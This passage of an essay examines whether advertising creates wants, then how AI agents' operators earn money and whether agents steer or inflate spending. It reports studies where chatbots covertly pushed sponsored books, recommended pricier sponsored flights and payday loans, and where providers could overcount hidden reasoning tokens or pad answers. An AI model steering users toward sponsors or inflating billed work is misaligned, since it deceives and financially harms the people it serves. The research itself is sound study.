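4. Satisfying such wants is therefore weak evidence that people are better off. Welfare may be no higher when a society produces more.

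Galbraith thought strange or frivolous wants could be worth satisfying. He imagined a man whom demons gave a passion for silk shirts one morning and orange squash the next, and thought the man would have every reason to go and find them. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying these passions only stirred them up, he might do better to get rid of some demons than to keep looking for goods.

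Friedrich Hayek, an economist and critic of socialism, accepted in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that we learn most of our wants from other people. He thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he denied that a want is less important because it is learned. He argued that literature would be worth very little by Galbraith's reasoning, since nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature.

 

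Hayek objected that we can't judge how much a want matters from where it came from, and this defeats the second step as Galbraith states it. Wants that depend on persuasion can also be urgent, though Galbraith argued that they can't be, because nobody has to tell a hungry man he needs food. A patient with high blood pressure may feel well and see no need for treatment until a doctor explains the danger.

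A weaker version of Galbraith's conclusion still holds. If a company causes an itch and sells the lotion for it, high lotion sales show only that people itch. Hayek shows that people can benefit from a want they learned from a seller, but a purchase alone doesn't show that they did.

Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought this impossible, because rival producers try to persuade consumers to want other things and people learn from one another. An AI agent that handled all of someone's shopping would weaken rival producers' influence, since it would choose which of their offers that person heard about.

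### Judging a purchase when tastes have changed

If advertising changes what people want, economists have to decide whether to judge their purchases by their old tastes or their new ones. Dixit and Norman (1978) used both standards in *Advertising and Welfare*.

Suppose a cruise company sells 40 cabins at $600 each, and each cabin costs the company $200 to provide. A campaign makes everyone willing to pay $100 more. The company raises its price to $650 and sells 45 cabins, so its profit before campaign costs rises from $16,000 to $20,250.

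The campaign's combined benefit to passengers and the company comes from the five extra cruises. By their old tastes, the new passengers value a cabin at $575 on average, which is $375 more than it costs to provide, so the total benefit is $1,875. By their new tastes, they value it at $675, and the total benefit is $2,375. Whether the campaign was worthwhile depends on what it cost.

| Cost of campaign | Change in company's profit | Combined gain by old tastes | Combined gain by new tastes |
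|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | +$2,750 | +$375 | +$875 |
| $2,000 | +$2,250 | −$125 | +$375 |
| $3,000 | +$1,250 | −$1,125 | −$625 |

A $3,000 campaign is wasteful whether judged by passengers' tastes before the advertising or after it, but the company still runs it because 40 people who would have gone anyway now pay $50 more each. That $2,000 only moves from passengers to the company. In Dixit and Norman's model, a monopolist advertises too much whenever advertising raises the price, even when judged by the new tastes.

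*The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) describes two weaknesses in this result. Advertising doesn't always raise prices, and the calculation leaves out any extra enjoyment for the original 40 passengers. If the campaign really makes each cruise worth $100 more to them, perhaps because cruises now impress the neighbours, those passengers gain $4,000 and the $625 loss becomes a gain of $3,375. *Advertising and Welfare* (Shapiro, 1980) adds that advertising can bring in customers who value the product more than some existing buyers do, a gain that Dixit and Norman ignore.

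Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, assume that tastes never change, so they don't have to decide whether sellers serve old tastes or create new ones. They argue that people want basic things such as prestige or rest, and buy goods to produce them. Advertising changes what people believe a good will produce. If someone thinks a $600 cruise provides three days' worth of rest, each day's worth costs $200. If a brochure persuades them that the cruise provides four days' worth, the apparent price falls to $150, and they may book it although they want rest no more than before.

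Stigler and Becker acknowledge that the belief can be false, so under their theory a seller can still be blamed for misinforming buyers, though not for creating a want. The theory is also hard to test, because an economist can redescribe almost any new desire as a new belief about how to satisfy an old desire.

*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) treats an advertisement as something people consume along with the product. The advertisement makes the product more attractive, whether or not people like the advertisement itself. They would pay to see one they like, but need compensation, such as a free television programme, to watch one they dislike.

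Quiggin (2006) points out in *Becker and Murphy on advertising* that an advertisement can increase demand while making people worse off, by making them discontented with what they own. Suppose a woman gets $100 worth of pleasure from her old trainers and would get $120 from a new pair that costs $60, so she keeps the old ones. An advertisement then makes the old pair seem shabby. Now she would get only $40 from them and $110 from the new pair, so she buys the new pair, which is worth $50 to her after subtracting the price. Given her new tastes, buying was the right decision, but she is $50 worse off than if she had never seen the advertisement.

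Quiggin concludes that most advertising is a "bad" in Becker and Murphy's sense, since viewers put up with it for the sake of the programmes. Users might likewise put up with an AI agent's sales pitch because they find its help useful.

### Whether advertising increases total consumption

If advertising creates wants on a large scale, it should increase total sales of a product, not only move buyers between brands. The studies Bagwell reviews give mixed results. More advertising was associated with higher total sales of oranges and cars in the United States, but not of instant coffee in Britain. For American cigarettes, one study found that advertising increased total sales and three found no increase.

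Lambin (1976) studied 107 brands in eight Western European countries. A brand's advertising raised its own sales and tended to reduce the sales of its rivals, which often responded by advertising more. He found only limited evidence that advertising increased total demand. After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television, brands' market shares became more stable, which suggests that the advertisements had been moving smokers from one brand to another.

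These comparisons are difficult to interpret because companies may advertise more when sales are already rising. Bans are difficult to interpret for a different reason. Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2014) explain in *The Effects of Banning Advertising on Demand, Supply and Welfare* that the effect of banning junk food advertising also depends on how companies set prices. If companies respond to a ban by competing on price, people could end up eating more. Random assignment avoids both problems, and in the British trading experiment, notifications increased the total number of trades.

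Total sales of one product can rise without people wanting more overall, since a family that buys more oranges may buy fewer apples. But studies of coffee and cigarettes can easily miss want creation, because nearly everyone already knows these products. A company launching a new kind of product has no rivals' customers to take. Bagwell's evidence also ends in 2003, before advertisers could tailor messages to each person's phone. It is better evidence that advertising steers buyers between familiar brands than it is for Galbraith's broader claim, but it doesn't rule that claim out.

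### Telling people where a want came from

A learned want can be good, so we need a way to identify the ones people would rather not have. We could tell people how a want arose and see whether they still endorse it. A reader who learns that her taste for Jane Austen came from a teacher will probably keep reading Austen. A couple who were content to spend August at home may reconsider a cruise if they learn that their travel agent suggested it for the commission.

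This test can reject useful wants. A patient who hears that the clinic profits from blood pressure tablets may stop wanting them, even though they would prevent a stroke. The test can also miss unwelcome wants, because people who have paid for a cruise may invent reasons for having wanted it all along. The explanation itself can influence the answer, which complicates debriefing users of an AI shopping agent.

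### Paying to be rid of a want

People sometimes pay for help in resisting a want. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits, most of which they couldn't immediately override. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group used the apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the control group. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits.

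Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31% of participants' use of these apps. But the apps may still be worth having, and a person can want to scroll for half an hour less without wanting to give up Instagram. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts the loss from this overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users start at $50 billion.

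Willingness to pay to lose a want doesn't identify people who don't recognise the problem, and participants did slightly underestimate how much they would use the apps in future. It also doesn't show who caused the want, since someone might pay to lose a craving for chocolate that no seller cultivated.

A person may also refuse to give up a product alone but be glad if it disappeared for everyone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. In an early version of the paper, users had to be paid $59 on average to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

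*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) finds that both platforms make students worse off on balance once the cost of being left out is counted. If the researchers had asked students only about leaving by themselves, both platforms would have looked valuable. The paper calls this a product market trap. Hayek expected the example of other people to protect consumers from any one seller, but here other people keep users on the platform.

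Wishing that a product didn't exist doesn't prove that its seller manipulated anyone, though. A student might wish that nobody paid for exam coaching and still buy it because everyone else does, even if the coaches never advertise.

### Wants that fade when the prompting stops

If someone loses interest in trading a month after the broker stops calling, the calls were probably sustaining the interest. The effects of advertising often fade in the same way. One survey that Bagwell cites found that advertising's effect on sales mostly disappears within six to nine months.

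But some induced wants last because they become habits. Allcott and colleagues also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the first three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the next three. If a temporary payment can reduce use for weeks after it ends, temporary prompting can presumably increase it for weeks too. The most habit-forming products could therefore pass a test based on whether a want fades with time.

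Lasting wants can also be good. Stigler and Becker give the example of music, which people enjoy more as they learn to appreciate it. Some good wants fade quickly, such as the wish to exercise once a trainer stops phoning. To separate harmful habits from welcome ones, Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether people would choose in advance to allow themselves more of the activity or to restrict it.

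Waiting to see whether a want fades works better for repeated choices than for single large ones. By the time a couple's enthusiasm for a cruise fades, they may already have paid for it, so an audit would need to record what they wanted before the agent spoke to them.

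## How AI agents earn money and which revenue grows with use

A travel agent on commission earns more when a client books a tenth night in Lisbon. Whether an AI agent's operator also earns more depends on what it charges for, and many operators charge for several things. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue for the company, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT: subscriptions, sales to businesses, fees from developers who use its models, and advertising, which supports the free version.

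The table lists the main revenue models of late 2026. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. An affiliate payment is a commission that a shop pays when someone follows a link to it and buys something.

| Revenue model | Who pays | What the revenue grows with | Steering it rewards | Demand inflation it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | User | Subscribers, and the price of their plans | Towards a dearer plan | Reliance on the agent, upgrades |
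| Charge per token | User or developer | Text processed | Towards models with a higher profit margin | Longer answers, more steps |
| Advertising | Advertiser | Clicks, and what a click is worth | Towards advertisers | More shopping, more clicks |
| Checkout fee | Shop | Purchases made in the chat | Towards shops that pay the fee | More and larger purchases |
| Affiliate payment | Shop | Purchases made through a link | Towards the highest commission | More and larger purchases |
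| Fee per completed task | User or business | Number of tasks | Towards tasks that are easy to finish | More tasks, or one task split into several |
| Retailer's own assistant | Shopper, through the price of the goods | The retailer's sales | Towards the most profitable goods | Fuller baskets, more frequent orders |

### Subscriptions

With a flat subscription, each extra task reduces the operator's profit. Suppose users pay $20 a month and each task costs the operator 10 cents in computing. The operator keeps $15 from a user who runs 50 tasks a month and loses $10 on one who runs 300. It therefore has no reason to invent work, but some reason to give short answers or use a cheaper model, much as doctors who receive a fixed sum per patient provide less care.

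A subscription can still reward an agent for seeming indispensable, for instance by ending every answer with an offer to help with something else. A subscriber who never opens the app will eventually cancel, and the most profitable customer relies on the agent every day but asks it easy questions.

Operators also earn more when users upgrade. If a $20 monthly plan stops at 200 tasks and the next plan costs $100, a user who comes to want more than 200 tasks and upgrades pays another $80 a month. The operator profits if the extra tasks cost it less than $80, so it gains most from users who upgrade but barely exceed 200 tasks.

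If the operator also takes a commission on hotel bookings, the subscription does nothing to weaken that incentive.

### The rise and fall of a checkout fee

OpenAI has tried commission in nearly its simplest form. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let American users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) explains that merchants paid "a small fee" on each completed purchase. For merchants using Shopify's shopping software, the fee was 4% from 26 January 2026, according to Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics*. Amazon typically charges its sellers 15%.

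At 4%, OpenAI would earn $4 if a user bought a $100 pair of running shoes, $6 if the user bought a $150 pair instead, and nothing if the user kept their old shoes. OpenAI said that the fee didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. But ChatGPT ranked merchants selling the same product based partly on whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI said this was for the user's convenience, which is plausible, but the ranking also favoured merchants who paid OpenAI.

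The arrangement lasted about five months, until OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, "at least for now", according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Few merchants had joined. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* quotes Shopify's president as saying only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools. Shoppers now find Shopify merchants' products in ChatGPT and pay in the merchant's own online store, Retail Insight Network reports, so the 4% fee no longer seems to apply to any purchases.

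Walmart found that the share of visits ending in a purchase was only a third as high when shoppers bought inside ChatGPT as when they were sent to its website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). This suggests that people prefer to pay on the retailer's site, but an agent can inflate demand without handling the payment. If the shopper bought the shoes on the merchant's site, an affiliate payment would give the operator the same 4% incentive.

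Other companies kept their checkouts. In early 2026 Microsoft's assistant Copilot let users buy directly, and Google let brands place offers in the shopping comparisons of AI Mode, its conversational search, according to Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About AI in the Ecommerce & Advertising Landscape* (2026). At the time, neither company charged merchants more than Shopify's usual processing fee, though Marketplace Pulse suspects they were forgoing fees to gain market share and would charge later. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a checkout called Instant Buy. Anthropic earns money mainly from subscriptions to its Claude models and per-token charges.

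### Advertising

OpenAI's advertising grew quickly while its checkout fee disappeared. It began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday. The last figure probably overstates an ordinary week, since Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year. OpenAI's goal is $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

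*OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* describes how advertisers on ChatGPT can bid for each click and track what people do afterwards. An operator that sells clicks doesn't directly earn more when users buy more, but it can earn more through higher bids. Suppose a shop makes $40 on each rug it sells, and one click in twenty leads to a sale. Each click is then worth $2 to the shop. If users become more willing to buy and one click in ten leads to a sale, each click is worth $4, and shops competing for the ad space will bid more per click.

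The ads appear below ChatGPT's answer with a label, according to Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT*. This separation makes steering easier to notice than demand inflation. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a rug. If the answer only explains how to treat the stain, the ad below it might be for a $10 cleaner, but if it adds that the rug is probably past saving, the ad might be for a $400 rug. The second answer could earn the operator more without mentioning any advertiser, and the label on the ad wouldn't tell the user that the answer had prompted them to want a new rug.

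### Bills that users cannot check

Developers who build on a language model usually pay by the token, as do many companies whose coding and research agents run on one. A seller of tokens, like a repair garage, can charge for work it never did or do more work than the customer needs.

A provider that charges by the token can bill for tokens its model never generated, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the user would see the same word and pay twice as much. They show that a provider could do some of this undetected even if it had to reveal how likely the model was to produce each token. With one small model, their method overcharged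 users by up to 11.2% under the most permissive settings, but by only 0.28% under the strictest. The method is a proof of concept, and they don't accuse any provider of using it.

Competition may not prevent overreporting, because a dishonest provider could appear cheaper by advertising a price per token 20% below its rival's, then report 25% more tokens and collect the same amount for each answer. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, if a bill is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only basing the price on the characters in the text removes the incentive to overreport. An operator paid by the character gains nothing from splitting "Damascus" into more tokens, but it still earns more from a long answer than from a short one.

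Users can count the characters of an answer they receive, but not those of the reasoning that many models write first, which providers often hide while charging for it. Hidden tokens often make up most of the bill, according to *CoIn* (2025), which proposes an outside auditor to verify them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) cites a test of OpenAI's o3 model that cost $66,772, more than 60% of it for hidden reasoning. Overstating the hidden tokens by 30% could cost the customer over $12,000. A provider could also pad the reasoning with irrelevant text, which *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) treats as a separate form of inflation because a correct count wouldn't expose it.

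Real bills seem to be mostly accurate. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checked ten gateways, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, eight charged what their published prices implied, and two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. OpenAI's own bill was correct. But GPT-4o doesn't produce hidden reasoning, so the check didn't cover charges for it, which are the hardest to verify.

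Billing errors become harder to find when one agent's work passes through several companies. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that a bill can count one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. They propose that an auditor match every call the customer's system accepted to exactly one receipt. This would catch double billing but not unnecessary calls.

### Longer answers

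A padded answer inflates demand in the same way as a taxi driver's detour. Padding is hard to detect because nobody outside the company knows how long the answer would have been without it. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get around this by asking each question twice, once as written and once with a request for a longer answer. The request should make an honest service's answer much longer, but a service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them.

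Chen and colleagues used this method to audit 15 services that resell GPT models, asking each 20 questions, and found signs of padding in seven. In laboratory tests on models they controlled, the method raised false alarms less than 2% of the time on average. The evidence against the seven may be weaker than that rate suggests, because the results also varied with the model each service claimed to sell. The audit flagged six of the eight services that offered GPT-5.4 or its smaller version, but none of the four that offered the older GPT-4o mini. Perhaps GPT-5.4 responds less to a request for length, whoever sells it. Running the same audit on OpenAI's own service would help settle this. Chen and colleagues also say that the signals don't prove deliberate padding.

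### Do agents do more work than the task needs?

Coding agents use far more tokens than chatbots because they read files, try changes and run tests, and at each step they reprocess most of what came before. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models each attempt 500 real programming problems four times. The attempt that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and some attempts used 30 times as many as others on the same problem. Using more tokens didn't reliably improve accuracy, which rose slightly from the lowest-token attempt to the next and then levelled off. In the highest-token attempts, the agents did a lot of repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

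Agents were also slow to give up, and customers pay for failed attempts too. On problems that every model failed, Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens than on problems that every model solved, and GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, tried to separate necessary work from waste. They had a language model mark passages the agent didn't need, such as repeated plans, rereadings of an unchanged file, and detours that led nowhere. By this standard, about 18% of the tokens agents produced were waste. Detours made up most of it, and many were reasonable at the time, just as it is reasonable for a mechanic to check the battery before finding a fault in the alternator.

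To check the judgements, Zeng and colleagues deleted repetition and padding from one model's reasoning while it worked. This removed 41% of the reasoning on programming problems, and the success rate rose from 89.0% to 89.5%. On a broader set of tasks it removed 46%, and the success rate fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Much of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary, though perhaps not all of what they cut.

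### Unintended waste and waste that pays

Much of this waste looks like ordinary bad engineering. Zeng and colleagues found that three coding tools from different developers started programs in the wrong environment, which caused errors and repeated attempts. One tool offered the model a time limit that the tool then rejected. Customers also contribute to the waste. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) finds that describing the job more carefully can substantially reduce the cost of some coding tasks.

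An operator can profit from waste it didn't plan. If it charges by the token, it collects money for every repeated attempt, so fixing the fault that causes them reduces its revenue. If it sells a flat subscription, it pays for the repeated attempts itself and saves money by fixing the fault. The same fault might therefore last longer under token pricing. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues compared the same agent under both kinds of pricing, so their studies show that agents do needless work but not that charging by the token causes it.

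Customers can switch from expensive agents to cheaper ones. In Bai and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. A company that spends heavily on coding agents would notice a difference that large, but it probably wouldn't notice an agent padding its token use by 10%, because the cost of a single problem can double from one attempt to the next. It also can't rely on a quote from the agent, because the models predicted their own token use poorly and consistently underestimated it.

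The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, may be the clearest opportunity to sell unneeded work. When Zeng and colleagues raised Kimi-K3's effort from low to high, its success rate rose from 69.7% to 78.4% and it used about a million more tokens. Raising the effort from high to the maximum used another 0.8 million tokens with no measurable improvement. A provider that made the maximum the default, or whose agent recommended it for every job, would be selling real work that most customers didn't need. Few customers would find out, because they would have to run the same job again at the lower setting.

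Charging for each completed task would remove the reward for such waste, since the operator would pay for the extra tokens and earn nothing from failures. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite a proposal by Saig and colleagues (2025) to pay providers by performance to stop them from secretly substituting cheaper models. But an operator that earns $1 for each complaint its agent resolves gains if the agent closes one too early and the customer has to open another. The operator also has no reason to tell a business that half of the tasks aren't worth doing.

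### Who owns the agent

An AI assistant on a retailer's website is in much the same position as a shop assistant, whom customers expect to suggest extra purchases. It can't easily recommend a rival shop, and the retailer gains from almost anything the assistant adds to the basket. If the retailer also runs a marketplace for other sellers, it can earn both commission and advertising fees from them. Marketplace Pulse estimates that someone who sells $1 million of goods a year on Amazon pays about $150,000 in commission and another $100,000 to $150,000 for advertising. Amazon's own assistant can therefore increase the company's income by selling more or by favouring sellers who advertise.

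A shopper's own agent can compare shops, and it can also tell the shopper that their old shoes are fine. This makes it potentially much better for the shopper, because it protects them from the shop's interests. It doesn't protect them from its operator's interests, however. If the operator earns money from sales, the agent is also more dangerous, because the shopper sees less reason to be on guard.

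The two kinds of agent are becoming harder to tell apart. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as agents that users can talk to after clicking an ad. The advertiser sponsors the agent, so a user who opened ChatGPT for independent advice can click an ad and end up talking to a seller's representative. Choi (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

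Sellers can also try to influence an agent without paying its operator. TIME magazine has created articles for AI systems to read that contain information brands paid to include, according to IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*. An agent that draws on such an article may pass the information to the user without the "sponsored" label. Perplexity has reportedly blocked TIME's sponsored content from influencing its models. An operator that earns nothing from a sale has less reason to want the sponsor's message in its answers, but it still has to detect the message to keep it out.

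In February 2026 Amazon, the largest American online marketplace, announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, whose ChatGPT many people use when they shop. This doesn't show that ChatGPT favours Amazon, but a user who wants to know who gains from a recommendation may have to look at who owns a stake in the agent's developer as well as at the fee on the purchase.

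## AI agents that sell: redirected choices and total spending

An operator that earns money from sales has a reason to steer its users toward particular products and to get them to buy more. By late 2026, there was much better evidence on whether AI agents can steer users than on whether they can get them to buy more. Steering is fairly simple to test, because researchers can offer people a fixed set of products, have a chatbot promote some of them and count what people pick. To test for demand inflation, they also have to find out what, if anything, people would have bought without the chatbot.

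### A chatbot that promotes sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) offered 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books a free e-book of their choice from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books each person saw, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

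Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. One of its four versions listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third had the same instructions, but participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

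| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in share keeping it, once told about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
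| Persuading chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | About −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, and the five models didn't differ significantly.

The chatbots steered people toward sponsored books partly by neglecting the others. On average they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often added warnings about the unsponsored books or described them flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this. Praise didn't predict their choices, but the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, so there was little variation from which to measure its effect. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims.

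More than half of the people who had been warned by a label still chose a sponsored book (55.5%, compared with 61.2% without labels). The difference is small enough to be chance, but the experiment doesn't prove that labels are useless, because the data are also consistent with a fall of 15 points and the two groups took part a few weeks apart.

Few people noticed the persuasion. The chatbot that hid its aim nearly doubled the share of sponsored choices compared with search, yet only 15% of its users reported bias. That is barely above the level of general suspicion, since about 12% of people reported bias even on the search page, and they were hardly better than chance at saying which books it favoured.

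### Flights, homework and payday loans

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handle a conflict between a user and a sponsor. Its instruction was gentler than that of Salvi and colleagues, who told their chatbots to persuade. In the main test, the model is a booking assistant for a travel site that has sponsorship deals with some airlines. A user asks for a flight, and the model can offer a sponsored one or a similar unsponsored one for little more than half the price.

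Most models usually recommended the expensive sponsored flight, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. But the models varied a lot. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Pro never recommended it and Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 27% of cases. Most models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off.

A traveller who takes a $1,300 flight instead of a $600 one has switched airlines and spent $700 more, so this test covers demand inflation as well as steering. But in both cases, the user had already decided to travel.

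Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth. Most models adjusted their recommendations to what the user could afford but responded less consistently to the size of the commission. Unlike the stockbroker in the earlier model, an AI agent doesn't keep the commission, so a lower rate may do little to reduce steering unless the operator changes the agent's instructions. This evidence is limited because many models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate.

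Better instructions don't always work either. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, most recommended the sponsored flight less. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

Two further tests come closer to selling people something they don't need. In one, a student asks for help with a maths problem, and the operator has sponsorship deals with study services. Every model solved the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned a sponsored service in 47% of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39%, Claude 4.5 Opus in 25% and GPT-5.1 in none. In the other test, a user in financial trouble asks for advice, and the sponsors are payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The instructions said to promote the lenders only when the user would benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested such a loan, while all the other models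 did so at least 60% of the time.

The loan result also held in a second set of models. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of them new. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned payday loans in all 200 trials, and the ten new models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so they include a few answers that advised against the loans.

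In the flight test, the ten new models recommended the sponsored option 47% of the time on average, but only 1% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the flights. Asking for a table takes very little effort, but it only protects people who know to ask. It also helps them choose between two flights, not decide whether the trip is worth taking. Maier and colleagues don't expect comparison tools to solve the problem with loans.

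They also found that the measurements are easy to get wrong. At first they gave the grading model too little room to finish its reasoning, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, low enough to suggest that the problem barely existed.

All these tests measure what models do when an operator tells them about a sponsor. They don't show that operators do this. Researchers have begun to develop audits for this, such as *TourMart* (2026), which tests AI travel agents for commission steering.

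### Advertisements that the agent reads

An agent can also pick up advertising from its tools. Many agents call outside tools, such as a hotel search, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The company that runs the tool can put a paid link in the results, and the agent then decides what to pass on to the user. This puts another business that is paid based on activity between the user and the shop, even if the agent's operator earns nothing from the sale.

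Such advertising was still rare in November 2026, when Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for it in *Ads for Agents*. They found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%) of 101,363 tool servers that anyone could query. That is a minimum, since they couldn't inspect servers that require a login. They also found 173 advertising networks that cater to AI agents, so advertisers may well expect growth.

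Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit label, and about two-thirds of the links hid where they led. When the researchers changed a question about a topic into a request to buy something, many tools returned a different set of ads, but no tool changed how clearly it labelled them.

A label may matter more to an AI agent than to a person. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), three models from that year shopped on an invented website and were less likely to choose a product when it was tagged "Sponsored". All three also strongly preferred products in the top row, and telling them to ignore position hardly reduced this preference. When a seller used AI to rewrite a product's description, the product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the trials.

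The agents in this experiment had to buy exactly one of eight products, much as the e-book readers had to choose one book. This design works well for studying steering, but it rules out buying nothing, which may be the option a shopper on a tight budget needs most.

### An accurate assistant that leaves some shoppers worse off

Shoppers can also lose when nobody is trying to steer them. In the model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026), an assistant ranks products correctly and prices fall, but some people still end up worse off. The model relies on the idea that people comparing two products give too much weight to whichever feature stands out.

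In a hypothetical example, a shop sells two coffee machines. The better one is worth $200 to a certain shopper and costs $100, while the basic one is worth $80 to her and costs $50. The better machine offers two and a half times the value for twice the price, so its quality stands out. She buys it and is $100 better off.

The shop then adds an assistant that can also find another seller's mid-range machine, which is worth $160 to her and costs $64. The new competition lowers the price of the best machine to $95 and the basic one to $45. The assistant shows her the two machines that suit her best. The best machine would now leave her $105 better off, and the mid-range one $96.

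The best machine costs nearly half as much again as the mid-range one but is worth only a quarter more to her, so the price now stands out. Suppose this leads her to give quality half its proper weight. She then counts the extra $40 of value as $20, which is less than the $31 difference in price, and buys the mid-range machine. Her gain from the purchase is $96, which is $4 less than before the assistant arrived, even though the machine she used to buy is still available and has become cheaper.

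Her own comparison caused the mistake, so an agent that chose for her would have picked the best machine. She spent $64 instead of $100, so the assistant didn't inflate her demand. In Guo and colleagues' model, some shoppers lose this way while shoppers as a group gain. When the shop sells the best and mid-range machines instead, the assistant can also lead people who had bought nothing to buy the basic one and be better off. An assistant can therefore increase the number of purchases by serving people well.

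### Whether people buy more

The e-book experiment gives weak evidence of how much people wanted the books they chose. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Salvi and colleagues predicted that people who had talked to a chatbot would keep their books more often than people who had used the search page. The share who kept their books ranged from 30% to 39%, and no two versions differed significantly.

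Comparing the versions in pairs could miss a modest effect. On average, about 38% of people kept the book after talking to one of the three persuading chatbots, compared with about 32% of those who used the search page or the neutral chatbot. This is only weak evidence that persuasion made people want their books slightly more, because the researchers hadn't planned to group the versions this way and two of the three persuading groups took part later than the others.

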